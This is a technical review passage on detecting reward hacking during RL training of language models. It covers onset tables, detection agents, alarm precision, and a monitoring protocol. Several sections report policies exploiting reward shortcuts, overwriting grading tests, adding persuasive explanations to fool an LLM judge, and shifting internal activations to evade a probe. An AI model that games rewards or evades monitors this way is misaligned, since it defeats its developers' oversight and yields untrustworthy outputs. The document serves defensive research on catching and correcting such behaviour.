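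The onset rule has two conditions. The average gap between the biased and clean scores must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which, with a bonus of 0.5, corresponds to 16, 20 or 24 percent of answers containing the feature. Fixed text patterns must also detect the shortcut in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent of the answers with near-perfect rewards. The researchers averaged both measures over five steps, centered on the current one, and found the first step that met both conditions for each of the 12 combinations of thresholds. They took the most common of these steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

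| Dataset and bias | Onset | Range | Log-reading agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, favored words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, favored words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

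The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Early in training, the odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were a little over half the odds in an unsuccessful one, so training for better answers did little to reinforce it. Polite phrases and favored words appeared about equally often in both, and the policy learned to exploit them much sooner. Shortcuts that look harmless because good answers also contain them may therefore be the first ones to monitor.

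The damage would also have been easy to miss in some runs. After training on HealthBench with favored words or polite phrases, the policy scored 44.4 and 43.2 on the benchmark, slightly above the reference policy's 42.8. The loss is clear only in comparison with a clean run, which scored 47.4.

#### The log-reading agent and the reasoning monitors

The last two columns of the table compare detectors that had no access to the clean score or the bonus. The Reward Hacking Detection Agent reads a log of prompts, answers, rewards and rubrics. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. The version in the table found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average.

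The reasoning monitor reads the policy's written reasoning and answers, but it gets only three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and doesn't search further. It missed all three HealthBench runs, as did a second version that was also given the reward. The agent used about 17 times as many tokens and could choose where to look, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading logs instead of reasoning. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also found all six cases, though they dated the onsets less accurately. Success probably depended on being able to compare many checkpoints.

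However, the researchers ran the detectors only on the six hacked runs, so they didn't measure false alarms on the two clean settings. A detector that flagged every run would also have caught all six. Even if the agent had raised no alarm on either clean run, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 78 percent. The results also don't give lead times, because the agent read complete logs after training had ended. When it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 454, six steps before the reference onset, it had already seen answers from later steps. CHERRL doesn't record separate attribute scores, so it doesn't test divergence between attributes.

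### Classifying changes by direction

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) organizes the evidence more simply. For each prompt, it compares answers from two successive checkpoints and records whether the learned reward and an outside judge's score each went up or down. The policies are about the size of GPT-2, and the judge is a Claude model that rates helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table covers 256 such comparisons under "aggressive PPO", which has no KL penalty.

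| Learned reward | Judge's score | Abahana's name for it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

A separate label, *evaluator gaming*, marks comparisons in which this judge and a second one, from OpenAI, move in opposite directions.

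The classification helps in deciding what to investigate. For instance, if both scores fall, training may be unstable, in which case repairing the reward model would not help. In one of Abahana's examples of reward hacking, an answer about tax software first recommended real products and later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its learned reward rose while both judges' ratings fell.

Abahana's main finding is that average scores miss some failures. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages never showed reward hacking between checkpoints, although the scores on some individual prompts did. This supports measuring changes prompt by prompt, but single ratings are noisy. In the table, the four combinations in which both scores changed are almost equally common. If the two scores moved independently, with each as likely to rise as to fall, counts this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.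 Some of the 37 cases are probably real, as the tax example suggests, but we can't tell from the total how many. A developer could find out by rating each answer several times and computing the same counts for a clean run.

#### Uncertainty-penalized PPO

Abahana also tested a reward that penalizes uncertainty. The method runs the reward model four times on each answer with random parts of its final layer switched off. If the scores have an average of R and a standard deviation of u, the policy receives

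(R − λu) / 1.554

where 1.554 is a fixed scaling constant. This is a cheap substitute for the reward ensembles described earlier. Under the same aggressive settings, reward hacking fell from 14.5 percent of comparisons to 11.3 percent with λ = 0.1 and 10.9 percent with λ = 0.5. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero, so the penalty may have had no effect. With λ = 0.5, comparisons in which both scores improved also became rarer, falling from 26 to 19.

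### An early-warning model and its false alarms

Abahana then trained a logistic regression to predict reward hacking before it happens. Its inputs, all from the earlier checkpoint, are the learned reward, the judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL divergence, and the answer's length, variety and repetition. The regression reached an AUC of 0.821, which means it gives a randomly chosen comparison with reward hacking a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without it about 82 percent of the time.

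Only 38 of the about 576 test comparisons (6.6 percent) involved reward hacking. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 30 of these cases (78.9 percent) and missed 8. It raised about 180 alarms in total, and 150 of them, or five out of six, were false (a precision of 0.167).

Precision depends on how common the problem is:

precision = recall × p / [ recall × p + f × (1 − p) ]

Here p is the share of cases with reward hacking, recall is the share of those cases that the alarm catches, and f is the share of cases without hacking that set it off. For Abahana's model, f is about 28 percent. If half of the comparisons had involved reward hacking, the same recall and f would have given a precision of 74 percent. Precision measured in a test with many hacked runs, such as the 60 percent in EvalStop's main simulation, by Zhang and colleagues, therefore doesn't apply to a setting where hacking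 is rare. Abahana sensibly recommends the model only for choosing which prompts and checkpoints to examine more closely.

The model may also simply be predicting regression to the mean. Its most heavily weighted input is the judge's previous score, and a higher score raises the predicted risk. A lower previous reward raises it too. An answer that got a high rating partly by luck will tend to get a lower one next time, and a reward that was unusually low will tend to rise. A falling rating and a rising reward together meet the definition of reward hacking, even if the policy hasn't learned an exploit.

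#### Why a random split isn't enough

Abahana randomly assigned 70 percent of the comparisons to training and 30 percent to testing. The 1,920 comparisons came from only 64 prompts, with 30 per prompt, so a prompt in the test set typically had about 21 comparisons in the training set. Comparisons from the same run and the same pair of checkpoints were also split between the two sets. More than half of the prompts had repeated cases of reward hacking, so the model could do well by learning which kinds of prompts and runs tend to lead to it.

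Successive comparisons also share answers. For example, the answer at step 400 is compared with the answers at both step 200 and step 600. If one of these comparisons is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test set includes an answer that helped determine a training label.

A developer needs to know whether the alarm will work on future runs. To test this, one can leave out a whole run, fit the model and choose the threshold on the others, and repeat this for every run. Leaving out prompts as well would show whether the alarm works on unfamiliar questions. Abahana acknowledges that the random split tests neither case. The same mistake is easy to make with attribute scores, because hundreds of checkpoints from three runs can look like a large dataset.

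### When hacking starts abruptly

An alarm is useful only if a warning sign appears before the damage is done, and *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that one always will. The paper describes agents trained with nine flawed rewards across traffic control, epidemic policy, blood-sugar management and a video game. With five of the rewards, larger policy networks did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a new kind of behavior, which the paper calls a *phase transition*.

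In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true objective was to keep commutes short. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept that car's passengers from reaching their destination. A developer who had studied only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this behavior. Checking the usual correlation between the scores would not have helped much either, because the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated in most of the settings.

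Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks, where 0.5 is chance. One detector's AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, so a detector that works well on one exploit can be useless on another.

These phase transitions happen as networks get larger, not as training proceeds, so they don't measure lead time. They mainly suggest that an alarm threshold set on clean runs of a small model may not suit a large one. But exploits can also spread quickly within a run. In CHERRL's HealthBench run with favored words, the shortcut appeared in 20 percent of the high-reward answers at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111. A developer who checked every 20 steps and waited for two checks above 20 percent would get the alarm at step 120, when the shortcut was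 already in most of these answers. The same rule would have worked well in the VerInstruct run with a fixed format, where going from 20 to 30 percent took 140 steps.

A rule that needs m checks in a row past the threshold, Δ steps apart, raises the alarm between (m − 1)Δ and mΔ steps after the signal crosses it. With Δ = 20 and m = 2, that is 20 to 40 steps. If the exploit takes over within 18 steps, there is no lead time, whatever the threshold. Checking more often shortens this delay, and averages over the training batches are available at every step.

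Developers could also time their checks by predicting roughly when hacking will start. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few runs how hacking on one prompt spreads to others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11 percent. The simulator also predicts the step by which a fifth of runs will have started hacking, and a developer could begin frequent checks well before then. This approach requires a program that can recognize the hacks, which is available for code but usually not for open-ended answers.

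If the alarm comes too late to prevent the damage, it can still limit the waste, provided the developer has saved earlier checkpoints.

### What to do after an alarm

The first response should be to pause the run and read answers. Those with the highest rewards and those whose attribute scores diverged the most are a good place to start. The sample should include answers from before, during and after the rise in the signal. In a CHERRL trial, an agent that mostly compared the first and last checkpoints recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116. Hiding which checkpoint each answer comes from also makes readers' expectations less likely to influence what they find.

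If the answers are fine, the developer resumes the run and records a false alarm. If there is hacking, the developer can *restore a checkpoint* from before the onset, which may be well before the alarm. With 32 saved checkpoints, a binary search locates the onset in five rounds of reading, as long as the exploit has become steadily more common. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't remove the incentive to hack, so the policy will probably find the exploit again. If the second attempt stays clean for longer, that is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because onsets vary so much between identical runs.

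*Repairing the score* deals with the cause. The developer can add the exploits to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, or rewrite the rubric criterion that the policy exploited. The developer can then quickly test the repaired score on the saved answers, where it should no longer rate the hacked ones above the others. The repaired score also needs a new baseline and threshold, because the old mean, standard deviation and correlations were computed from the old score.

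*Changing the weights*, by hand or automatically as in AMRP, is easier but less dependable, because points with a smaller weight can still be the easiest to get. Making those points depend on a correct answer, as Verma did with the search agent, removes the problem more directly.

The developer can also change the training prompts. In the coding task of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, every unmonitored run on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on an easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. When the policy can solve more problems honestly, correct answers compete better with hacks. But Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when the easy problems came first than with many other orders, perhaps because this leaves the hard problems for the end, when the policy produces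 few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

### Penalizing or filtering flagged answers

Automatically subtracting points from every answer the alarm flags may not prevent reward hacking. In the same coding experiments, the policy, Qwen3-4B, could get full marks by overwriting the tests that graded its code. The researchers tried two kinds of monitor, a language-model judge and a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They set both to flag about 5 percent of honest answers and penalized whatever the monitors flagged, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

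The incentives explain part of this. A hack earned 3.5 points, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, given that the policy solves 35 percent of the problems and is sometimes penalized by mistake. With the same figures, hacking earns more once the monitor's accuracy drops below about 83 percent. The penalty also means that training rewards the policy for making the monitor less accurate.

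When the judge penalized hacks, they increasingly came with plausible explanations and printed test results, which made the judge more likely to accept them. For example, 29 percent of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5 percent in unmonitored runs. When the probe was the monitor, the policy first found hacks that the probe had never been able to recognize, and later changed its internal activations so that the probe's scores dropped. Simulated monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70 or 90 percent did as well as the real monitors or better, because random errors give the policy no pattern to learn.

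Using a second judge outside the reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because a policy that learns to persuade one judge can also become more persuasive to others. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge in the reward fell by 43 percent, while that of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30 and 34 percent on the same answers.

*Screening* drops flagged answers from training without penalizing them. A dropped answer has no direct effect on the update, so training puts less pressure on the policy to change whatever the monitor measures. With probes, screening prevented the change in internal activations, but in some runs the policy still hacked in ways that the probe missed. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty. Screening out answers whose attribute scores diverge could also favor errors that the scores share, just as penalizing those answers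 could.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, while heavy ones made it rarer but encouraged evasion. Under the heaviest penalty that scaled with the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs degenerated into almost entirely wrong answers. Careful design can improve the results. In the biography task, a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier prompts together cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, although a redesigned probe cut it by only 9. A developer who intervenes automatically should therefore use a different monitor for the alarm than for the intervention, and keep checking it against human readers.

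### A combined protocol

1. Before training, choose the attribute scores, a fixed set of prompts, a held-out judge from another model family, and a rule for the onset that doesn't depend on the alarm. Record the baseline on the reference policy's answers.
2. Make several clean runs with the same model, scores and weights, and set one threshold for the whole run. Test it on other clean runs and on runs with a planted bias. If there is only enough compute for a few runs, treat the alarm as a prompt to read answers and not as a reason to stop automatically.
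3. During training, log batch averages of all attribute scores at every step. Score the fixed prompts at each checkpoint, and use the held-out judge often in the early steps. Compute changes for individual prompts as well as averages.
4. Run a stress test at regular intervals, even if the attribute scores agree.
5. When a signal stays above its threshold for two checks, pause the run and read answers from before, during and after the rise, without knowing which is which.
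6. If people confirm the hacking, restore a checkpoint from before the onset, repair the score that rewarded it, and recompute the baseline and threshold. Otherwise, resume the run and add it to the record of false alarms.
7. Keep the alarm's signals out of the reward, and have people or an unused judge evaluate the final model.
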